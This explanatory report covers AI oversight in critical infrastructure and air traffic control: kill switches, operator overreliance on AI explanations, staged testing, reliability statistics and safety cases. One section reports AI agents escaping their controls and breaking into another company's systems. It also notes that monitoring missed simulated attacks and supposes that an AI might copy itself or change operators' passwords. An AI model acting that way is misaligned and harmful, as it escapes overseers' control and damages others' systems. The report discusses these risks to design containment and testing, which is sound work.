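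In its 2023 survey, SANS found that a higher share of organisations, 56%, had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. That question had no 48-hour requirement, so the two figures don't show a decline. A plant may have enough skilled staff to run by hand for one shift but not for longer. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at serious risk.

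### Can a kill switch contain an AI?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of the US Congress responded with a bill to require kill switches. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues for such a switch and reports that the models had moved around the internet unchecked for four days.

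Those four days are also a reason not to rely on a switch, since nobody presses it before noticing a problem. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, favours containment, which means limiting beforehand what an AI can reach. Automatic detection is still unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Stopping an AI promptly doesn't undo what it has already done, and an AI with enough access might copy itself or change the passwords that its operators need. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that makes for bad policy.

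Most of these objections apply to an agent on the open internet and are weaker in a plant. The float switch works whether or not anyone has noticed that the AI is misbehaving. Even if the AI runs on a thousand servers, turning a single selector cuts it off from the valve, provided all its commands pass through that selector. This is a form of containment, and the owner has to build it in advance. If the AI can also log in to the engineering computers, it could alter the conventional controller's settings, and the plant would then fall back on a controller that the AI had changed. Owners should keep a verified copy of those settings for restoring them, and ensure that the AI can't reach the settings or the copy.

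A stop function can also cause harm if it is triggered unnecessarily. If a vendor can remotely halt equipment at a hundred waterworks, so can an intruder who steals the vendor's password. A remote command that only disconnects the AI is much less dangerous, provided the conventional controllers work. Commands that stop the machinery itself should be issued on site.

A plant can't switch off an attacker's AI. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security industry, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers. It recommends that US policy on AI security make the ability to keep operating through an attack a central aim. A plant under such an attack may have to disconnect its own AI, its vendor's remote access and its office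 network at the same time, and then rely on local controllers and the people on shift.

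## Do explanations help operators catch the AI's mistakes?

An operator who can disconnect the AI still has to notice when it is wrong. Vendors offer explanations partly to help operators notice, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts an output they could have known was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an operator who rejects a wrong one then does the right thing.

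| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 85 |

With explanations, the operators made seven more correct decisions, but they also accepted six wrong recommendations instead of four. If a single wrong switching action could black out a city, the grid's owner might be better off without the explanations. Experiments therefore need to report separately how people respond to right and wrong recommendations, but those with control-room staff have mostly measured trust and workload.

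### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Explanations helped most clearly in a factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). All the available workers on one shift at a Siemens electronics plant inspected 200 product pictures each. They had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the spot where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either the score alone or the score and a heatmap.

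| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI judgements followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad items. The AI alone achieved 95.6% in the factory. Workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than they would have by always agreeing with it. Nearly three quarters of the workers who saw heatmaps did better than the AI. Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

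As in the fictitious example, the radiologists improved overall but corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the improvement came from the healthy chests. The published figures imply that they wrongly reported a lesion in about 23% of healthy chests with heatmaps and 32% without.

The reference picture is a likely reason for this difference, though the two experiments were not designed to explain it. A factory worker could compare the coloured spot with the same spot on a good product and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had no picture of the same chest without the suspected lesion, so they could use the heatmap to see where to look but not to check whether the AI was right.

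### Telling people where the AI is weak

An explanation can also describe the AI's limits instead of its reasons. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025), participants controlled a changing process with the help of an AI. Only one of two groups learned about a specific weakness that could lead the AI to make errors. That group performed better, particularly when the AI erred, and the warning did not reduce people's trust once they had worked with the system. A second, more demanding experiment added a group without AI support, which performed worse than those who had it.

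With such a warning, operators know when to look closely, and they can learn it before the shift instead of reading it during an alarm. Swissgrid's engineers had a weakness like this to explain when a new pricing rule threatened to make the autopilot overshoot. But a warning can cover only known weaknesses, so for the rest, operators depend on what they can see in each case.

### When a language model writes the reasons

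Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested how written rationales affected 228 people screening 48 proposals for a health equity competition. The group consisted of 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared their decisions with those of a separate expert panel.

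The 2025 version of the paper found that people did better with AI recommendations than alone, and that adding a rationale made no difference. But the 2026 version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. People who read a rationale were particularly likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when the panel would have passed it. The researchers suggest that people relied on the rationale instead of checking the proposals themselves.

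*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post from the consultancy Okoone, reports that agreement with the AI was about 75% in both groups that saw its advice, with or without a rationale, and 54% among people who never saw the advice. If those figures are right, the rationale affected which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

This experiment's results looked different depending on the measure. In its account of an earlier version, the Harvard Business School AI Institute called the recommendations with a rationale "particularly effective", in part because screeners were more likely to follow them. A vendor who reports that operators accept more of an AI's advice when it comes with reasons may be describing the same effect. The experiment also has limited relevance to infrastructure, because the quality of a new idea is a matter of opinion and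 even the expert panel may have been wrong, whereas an operator can often check a claim about the grid against a meter.

Volunteers without special training show a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 volunteers judged from a table of facts whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each made 20 decisions with help from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw only its prediction. The others also read an explanation, which the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

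The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the text became more persuasive, but found no significant difference between any of the groups. The explanations did make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

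### Why preferences are a poor guide

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows how asking operators which explanations they find most useful can mislead an owner. Volunteers recruited online saw pictures of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave an answer and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four pictures of meals it considered similar.

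People answered 46% of the questions correctly without AI, 68% with only the AI's answer, and 74% with its answer and an explanation. The two kinds of explanation, similar pictures and an ingredient list, worked about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar pictures and 48% with the ingredient list. Yet 65% trusted the AI more when it gave the ingredient list, and 63% preferred it.

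The pictures helped by making the AI's mistakes easier to see. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plate with four pictures of fries could see that it was probably wrong. A list of ingredients sounds more authoritative, and readers have to think harder to notice an item that doesn't belong.

The preference also depended on the task. When the researchers asked another group to predict the AI's answers instead of judging the meals themselves, most people preferred the similar pictures. Tests in which people predict an AI's next decision, such as those described earlier, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people would use an explanation at work. When 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight also preferred the pictures. The researchers suspect that talking made them analyse the explanations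 more.

In one experiment in Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants undervalued explanations that complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. Operators' ratings can show whether a display is confusing or annoying, but an owner has to measure separately whether it helps them catch mistakes.

### Air traffic controllers

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI agents that propose changes of altitude or heading to controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers commented while watching two of these agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, calculates the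 most efficient routes for a whole group of aircraft.

For any selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that limited its safe options. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. This information came from the agents' own calculations, since Falcon has to identify the relevant aircraft before it can optimise their routes together. A list showed the most recent instructions.

The controllers used the display to find faults. In one case, Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers judged that the aircraft had never been relevant. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could see that this was unnecessary but not why Hawk was doing it.

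Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more to examine, but one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret". The controllers' trust depended mostly on the agents' competence. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, they became more critical of it. They often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and they did not always trust an agent even when it was safe and easy to follow.

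These preliminary results show that experienced people can use such a display to diagnose a mistake, but not how often controllers would do so while managing traffic themselves. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes the controllers caught or missed. Thinking aloud may also have made the controllers more attentive, as it seems to have done in the experiment with meals.

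In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) measured workload with scalp electrodes. Eleven experts, most of them instructors, and ten students near the end of their training took part at a French aviation school. An algorithm proposed how to keep aircraft apart. In one condition, the screen showed only the solution and the instructions to give. In the other, it also showed coloured zones for each aircraft, green where a change of route would leave more than seven nautical miles of separation and red where it would not.

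The coloured zones slightly reduced measured workload (p = 0.034), though workload varied far more between individual controllers than between the two conditions. The zones also made controllers somewhat more willing to use the tool, but didn't significantly change how much they thought it would improve their work. The study didn't measure whether anyone caught a wrong solution.

In interviews, the experts favoured the plain solution. They worried that the zones would clutter the radar display, hide important information and hold their attention too long. Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the AI proposed a different one. This doubt could help if the AI is right, but it could also lead a student to abandon a correct plan.

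### Process operators

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI assistant on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Two groups could look up a written procedure for each alarm. One group also had the assistant, which named the likely cause of a problem, listed the steps to take and recommended a controller setting. It gave an exact setting only if that setting fell within a range calculated by a second model, built by experts. Otherwise it gave the range.

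The group with the AI reacted faster, dealt with fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but brought the plant back to normal about as often as the other group. According to the paper's summary, the AI increased situational awareness, meaning people's grasp of what the plant was doing, but the detailed results show lower awareness with the AI. The eye tracking is consistent with lower awareness, because people with the AI looked mainly at the suggestion box and less at the full procedure. When many alarms went off at once, they found it difficult to follow the advice precisely and recover the plant.

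The comparison tests the whole assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of the named cause. The researchers also treated the AI's settings as the best possible ones and counted any departure from them as an error. This meant there were no planned mistakes to catch, and questioning the AI could only lower an operator's score. The paper reports 47 participants, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Overall performance was lower with the AI, but this is weak evidence because the paper defines that score in two different ways.

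*Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025) draws lessons from a project at a Norwegian wastewater plant. It argues that explanations should be targeted and should lead the user to act, and it discusses the consequences of inaccurate explanations. It is a position paper, so it offers practical experience but does not measure their effect. Its advice about action is still useful, because an explanation such as "the oxygen reading differs from the neighbouring sensor, so check for fouling" suggests a test that could prove the AI wrong, while "low oxygen contributed most to this alarm" leaves the operator to work out what to do.

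### Does a confidence figure help?

A confidence figure can change from case to case, so it can show operators which recommendations most need checking, while a fluent explanation may be worded just as confidently every time. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment (2024), in which uncertainty information led to better decisions than a prediction alone. They also cite a study by Alufaisan and colleagues (2021), in which explanations did not improve decisions in this way.

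How a display presents the AI's advice can affect how much people rely on it. According to the same review, Bo and colleagues (2025) compared ways of keeping people from relying too much on a language model while answering law school entrance exam questions. Reminders that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on the model appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but could also slow decisions, which is a serious problem when a line will overload in 18 minutes. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations, so a long explanation may partly offset the effect of a modest percentage shown next to it.

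In the factory and X-ray experiments, all the professionals saw a score for how sure the AI was. With the score alone, the factory workers still accepted 13.6% of the AI's wrong judgements and the radiologists 42.3%. No group worked without a score, so the experiments can't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. A poorly calibrated score can also do harm by leading operators to check the wrong cases.

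### Several options instead of one answer

An operator who receives one recommendation mostly has to decide whether to accept it. An approach called evaluative AI instead presents several options with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the person. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, as an application of this idea. For the grid in the specimen report, the result could look like this:

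| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Open the coupler at Birch | Aster–Birch peaks at 91% | Cedar–Birch reaches 97% if another element fails; switching can go wrong |
| Reduce solar output near Aster by 30 MW | No switching | The solar parks need compensation |
| Change nothing | No cost if the forecast is wrong | 85% chance of an overload; loading peaks at about 108% |

GridOptions presents this kind of evidence as figures. It searches for schedules that are good in different ways, for example one that lowers the highest loading and another that needs less switching, so the operator can see the trade-offs between them. This may reduce overreliance because there is no single answer to approve without checking. It may also help an operator who distrusts the AI, since they can use the comparison even if they dislike most of the schedules.

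However, the options can all be wrong at once because they come from the same forecasts and grid model. Comparing them won't reveal, for example, that the solar forecast is 50 MW too low, so the operator still needs the latest meter readings or a second forecast.

Another weakness is that operators can choose only among the tool's own plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's. That would encourage them to form a view before they see the AI's. A large difference between the two would be a reason to investigate. The researchers also suggest an alert when the tool proposes an action that operators haven't seen before. Such an action may be excellent or a sign of an error in the model, and either way it deserves more time than a routine one.

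The use of GridOptions has shown that such a tool can fit into a real control room and that experienced operators are willing to work with it. But the test with eight senior TenneT operators included no poor suggestions, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues give no measurements to support the claim that presenting several options reduces overreliance. TenneT could test that claim fairly easily by repeating the sessions with a few deliberately bad schedules among the good ones and comparing the results with those of operators who receive a single recommendation.

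### Reasons an operator can check in time

The explanations that helped people catch mistakes all gave them something to compare. The factory workers had a marked spot and a reference picture, the volunteers had similar meals next to the one on the plate, and the controllers had highlighted aircraft whose speeds they could read on the screen. The rationales for the innovation proposals offered mainly an argument, and people had no quick way to test it. The same difference exists between statements that might appear in a control-room report:

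| Statement | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Aster–Dale tripped at 13:52." | Look at the breaker's status and the current on the line |
| "Solar output near Aster is 25 MW above forecast." | Compare the meter reading with the forecast |
| "With the coupler open, Aster–Birch peaks at 91%." | Run a separate load flow, ideally with line ratings from another source |
| "Solar output contributed 40% to this recommendation." | Very little, because checking it means experimenting on the software |
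| "This is the safest option under current conditions." | Nothing, unless the report lists the other options |

A true statement can also persuade an operator, because checking it raises the operator's confidence without revealing what the report leaves out. The report should therefore include evidence against the recommendation, even though that evidence makes the report less convincing.

Operators don't always have time to use an explanation. Research cited by Cartocci and colleagues found that controllers value explanations most when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. When the AI proposes what they were about to do anyway, an explanation is often unnecessary and may add to their workload. The controllers at the French school wanted to call up the tools on demand, and thought the coloured zones were more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. A tower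 controller has only seconds to decide and may need just a coloured warning, while a controller of high-altitude traffic has time to explore alternatives.

For the ten-minute decision in the specimen report, the first screen could show the recommendation, one alternative, the strongest evidence against the recommendation, and the reading that would most quickly prove it wrong, which might be the metered solar output. A button could open the full load flow, the attributions and the dozens of other schedules for an operator who has noticed something odd or an engineer who investigates the next day.

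## What evidence should come before anyone relies on the system?

The AI should be tested on cases like the coupler at Birch before an operator has to use it with ten minutes to decide. Engineers usually introduce a new system to the real plant in stages, so that its early mistakes do little harm.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The AI processes past data | Bad forecasts, poor calibration, crashes on odd data | The effects of the AI's own actions |
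| Simulator | The AI acts on a model of the plant | How its actions add up over hours; behaviour in rare emergencies | Anything the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers carry out its commands on a simulated plant | Delays, wrong units, incompatible equipment | The real process |
| Shadow mode | The AI runs on live data, but its outputs have no effect | Late or missing data, present-day conditions | What would have followed from its outputs |
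| Advice | Operators accept or reject its proposals | Workload, and whether people catch mistakes | Behaviour when nobody approves each action |
| Limited authority | The AI acts by itself within narrow limits | How the plant responds | Rare events, and conditions outside the limits |

CISA and its partners recommend much the same order. Quick, rough tests come first, on equipment used only for testing, followed by more realistic tests with hardware in the loop. Only then should the AI go into production for further tests. The agencies don't say how much testing is enough, so each owner has to decide.

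It helps to write down the criteria before a stage begins, because a team that has worked on a system for a year will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. For the AI in the specimen report, they might look like this (the figures are fictitious):

| Move | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Simulator to shadow mode | No unexplained overload in 50,000 simulated recommendations |
| Shadow mode to advice | A full year of live data; engineers have reviewed every serious disagreement with the operators; operators on a simulator rejected 18 of 20 planted errors |
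| Advice to limited authority | The outside checks blocked every planted unsafe command; the conventional controls took over in time in every drill |
| Back to an earlier stage | One unsafe recommendation that passed all the checks, or forecasts stated at 80–90% that come true less than 75% of the time |

Reducing the AI's authority should take much less evidence than expanding it. One serious surprise is enough to return the AI to an advisory role while engineers investigate. If the surprise was a coincidence, the owner has lost only some time.

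Companies don't always get what they need from each stage. Swissgrid's operators hardly used Optimizer while it only gave advice, so they can't have judged many of its proposals during that stage.

Owners can also limit an AI's first use to one region. According to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive*, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to start in Washington with a tool that predicts traffic flow and possible conflicts, then expand it nationwide over one to two years. Washington is in one of the country's busiest air corridors, so using the tool there produces evidence quickly, but an early mistake would do less harm in a quieter region.

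### Shadow mode in air traffic control

Controllers reviewed Project Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, in the display study. The project planned a shadow trial for 2026, and Karp and Iannotta described its design in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent receives live data from the London Area Control Centre through a one-way connection. It instructs simulated aircraft in a digital twin of the airspace, and researchers compare its work with that of the controllers on duty.

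The comparison gets harder once the agent and the controller disagree. If the agent turns an aircraft that the controller left alone, the twin has to predict how that aircraft would have flown, without data on its weight or how fast its pilot would have reacted. When the twin simulates one sector of a past day, the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, so neighbouring controllers don't respond to the agent's changes. The longer the simulation runs, the more the result depends on the twin. Engineers can limit this by restarting the simulation from the aircraft's real positions every few minutes, but then they can't observe the long-term effects of the agent's plan.

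Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, report that the project recently gained access to the live data, and they list what could go wrong with it. Data may arrive late, so the twin needs to warn of excessive delays. Live weather data comes from forecasts, while the historical records contain weather reconstructed afterwards. The twin should also warn the agent when traffic falls outside the conditions for which engineers validated it. In a future operational system, the agent could then hand back control.

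### An examination for controllers, adapted for machines

In 2025 the agents took a version of the exam that human trainees take. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course at NATS, which follows UK regulatory requirements. The course has 39 objectives that instructors assess through practical work, such as identifying separation problems. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty in a fictional sector called Medway. The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations that stay hidden until it begins.

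An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades each area of competence on a four-point scale. A separate assessor reads the reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error rarely matters, but a pattern of errors does. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
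|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed, although the assessor noted that aircraft in both agents' runs always stayed the required distance apart, which is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Both agents would therefore have received full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation. Trainees must also learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more of them, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. The assessor found six failures to do this in Hawk's runs, as well as one unsafe instruction.

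The developers also learned from the written comments what to fix. In January, Hawk made short-term plans and sometimes failed to get aircraft to the altitude agreed with the next sector. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft reached its agreed altitude. But Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk may have done the same ones in both months, and some of the improvement may be specific to them.

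In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview from the air traffic industry's association, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for one agent's failure. The developers had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon concludes that the problem was processing power, not the agent's logic. He may be right, but real traffic imposes the same deadline, and an offline test with no time limit would have missed the problem.

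Grades like these are useful only if instructors largely agree. To test this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios, some with agents in control and some with human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Kendall's W, a related measure of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Randomly shuffled grades gave much lower figures. Instructors agreed as much about agents as about trainees.

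The paper calls this strong agreement, but at 0.59 a different instructor could quite easily have ranked two runs in the opposite order. Using more instructors would make the grades more consistent. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average grades from two panels of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81.

### What an exam for people leaves out

A short exam works for people partly because examiners know what to expect of them. A trainee who does well in three half-hour sessions will probably cope with similar traffic the next day and notice if the radar picture freezes. The basic course is also only the start of a controller's training.

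Nobody can assume the same of software. An agent may handle an exercise perfectly and then fail when one aircraft starts a few miles further north. An agent that controls many sectors can also make the same mistake in all of them at once. Conventional systems already carry this risk. On 8 September 2026, a software failure in the flight data system at the London centre delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. NATS (2026) found that no operator had done anything wrong. Testing one agent in one sector can't reveal a fault that stops a whole control centre.

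The exam also omits parts of the job, including radio communication and negotiations with neighbouring sectors. The researchers can switch off the simulated wind if an agent can't handle it. The twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait.

On the other hand, an agent can repeat an exercise a thousand times without getting tired or remembering the last attempt. Engineers can vary the wind, delay the pilots' responses, send a radar message twice or restart the agent in the middle of a run. The twin can also calculate, allowing generously for uncertainty, whether aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. Software can check this in every run, and it is close to the standard on which the instructors failed both agents.

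Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, makes such a check before it gives an instruction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It accepts only plans that keep all aircraft apart in every case. So far, the evidence consists of walkthroughs with controllers and tests on simplified traffic. Mallard also plans with the same twin that researchers use to test it, so the tests can't expose the twin's errors.

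### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose an AI fails in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, the owner needs enough trials that a system at that rate would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting through without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

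For a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 99% confidence, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999, or 46,050 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

By the same formula, three flawless exam runs would rule out only a failure rate above 63% per run, at 95% confidence. Collecting 46,050 half-hour runs in real time would take more than two and a half years around the clock. The Bluebird exam has too few runs to measure rare failures, but it is still informative because instructors look at how the agent works.

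A single failure raises the requirement to about 66,400 trials. Even an AI that fails only once in 100,000 trials, ten times better than required, has a 37% chance of at least one failure in 46,050 trials. If the owner fixes that failure, the earlier trials no longer count, because they tested a different program.

The owner needs ten times as many trials if they come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together. The trials must also resemble real use in their mix of conditions. If an AI fails once in 1,000 stormy hours and never in calm ones, and a tenth of all hours are stormy, it fails once in 10,000 hours overall. That rate doubles if storms become twice as common. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates reliability separately for each kind of situation.

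### When testing alone isn't enough

The most critical systems would need more testing than anyone can carry out. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours on average takes 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 525,000 years. A thousand identical plants running at once would still need 525 years, and their software and equipment would change many times in that period.

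*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem for self-driving cars. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet a target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles requires about 30 billion miles without a fatal event. When the paper was written, Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles.

Their answer is to count other evidence as well. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. The danger is that the assessor has to state a complete probability distribution, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might state only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most some very low value *ε*. The method then considers every distribution consistent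 with that statement and reports the worst result. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In the worst case, the rate is exactly *ε* if the assessor's belief is right and only just above *p* if it is wrong, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. With *ε* at one in 100,000 and *p* at one in 10,000, the formula gives:

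| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 51,100 |
| 90% | about 26,600 |
| 95% | about 18,300 |
| 99% | none |

The last row shows the method's weakness. An assessor who is confident enough at the start needs no tests, so the safety case depends on the grounds for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the design, in particular on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be sound. An owner may have such a record for a float switch or a trusted backup controller, but hardly anyone has one for a new neural network. The 99% here is the probability that the AI is good enough, whereas the classical 99% in the earlier table is the probability that a bad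 AI would fail the test. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain out of reach.

The method also suits a gradual start. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which assessors calculate the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. If an AI will make 100 switching decisions next month, the owner needs confidence about those 100, not about the next 30 years. Each month without a failure then adds evidence for allowing more decisions. The first month still carries risk, so the other protective layers have to be in place when it starts.

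Simulation is the other way to get more trials. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time could complete the 46,050 half-hour exercises in about ten days. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance its cars had driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it may be feasible to test a complete system sufficiently if engineers have a realistic simulation they can be highly confident in.

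However, the count applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a situation that arises in one real hour out of 1,000, and the AI always fails in it, the real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, no matter how many simulations the AI completes perfectly. Bluebird's twin treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Keane and colleagues trained the twin's model of aircraft performance on data from July to September 2019, so a million simulated hours might be little evidence of how the AI would perform in winter. The best use of a fast simulator is to search for failures, since each one it finds is informative even if the total count isn't.

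### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The owner has test counts, exam grades, proofs and operator studies, which can't be combined into a single number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Part of the safety case for the specimen report could look like this.

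**Constructed fragment: all figures are fictitious.**

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the operator opens the coupler at Birch as recommended, no line exceeds its thermal limit, even after the loss of one further element. |
| Context | Advice only. The 110 kV grid as it stood on 1 March. |
| Argument | A separate load flow rejects unsafe recommendations, so the claim doesn't rest on the AI's reasons. It rests on A and B. |
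| A: the check works | On a simulator, it rejected all 2,000 unsafe switching actions that engineers had prepared. |
| B: its data are accurate | In 1,000 past switching operations, measured loadings were at most 2.5 percentage points above the calculated ones. |
| Assumption | The line ratings in the software are valid for today's weather. |
| Open objection | The check describes the grid at 14:00, but solar output is still rising. |

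The objection is serious. In the specimen's check, the highest loading was 97%, on Cedar–Birch after the loss of another element. With an error of 2.5 points, the true loading could be 99.5%, leaving only half a point for any increase after 14:00. The software should therefore repeat the check for the forecast peak before the operator sees the recommendation.

Evidence that doesn't support this claim, such as the specimen's record of past forecasts, belongs outside this fragment. The claim can cover only thermal limits because nobody has checked dynamic stability.

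Keane and colleagues are building a case of this kind for Bluebird's twin. Its top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. They support this by following the data from the radar records through the simulation to the agents. They say that the case is unfinished and does not cover safety, and that operational use would require stricter thresholds and a search for ways the system could fail. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether engineers should assess a twin and its agents separately or together, because the combination may behave in ways that neither part does alone.

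One part of the Bluebird case illustrates a common criticism of the method, that a case can include evidence from a test that had no way to fail. Keane and colleagues claim that the twin reproduces the descents of Boeing 737-800s, and they support this by comparing the distributions of simulated and real airspeeds. The share of aircraft below a given speed differs by up to 16 percentage points between the two. They start from whether the distributions look similar and don't say how large a difference would be unacceptable, so a reader can't tell whether 16 points is good enough for training an agent.

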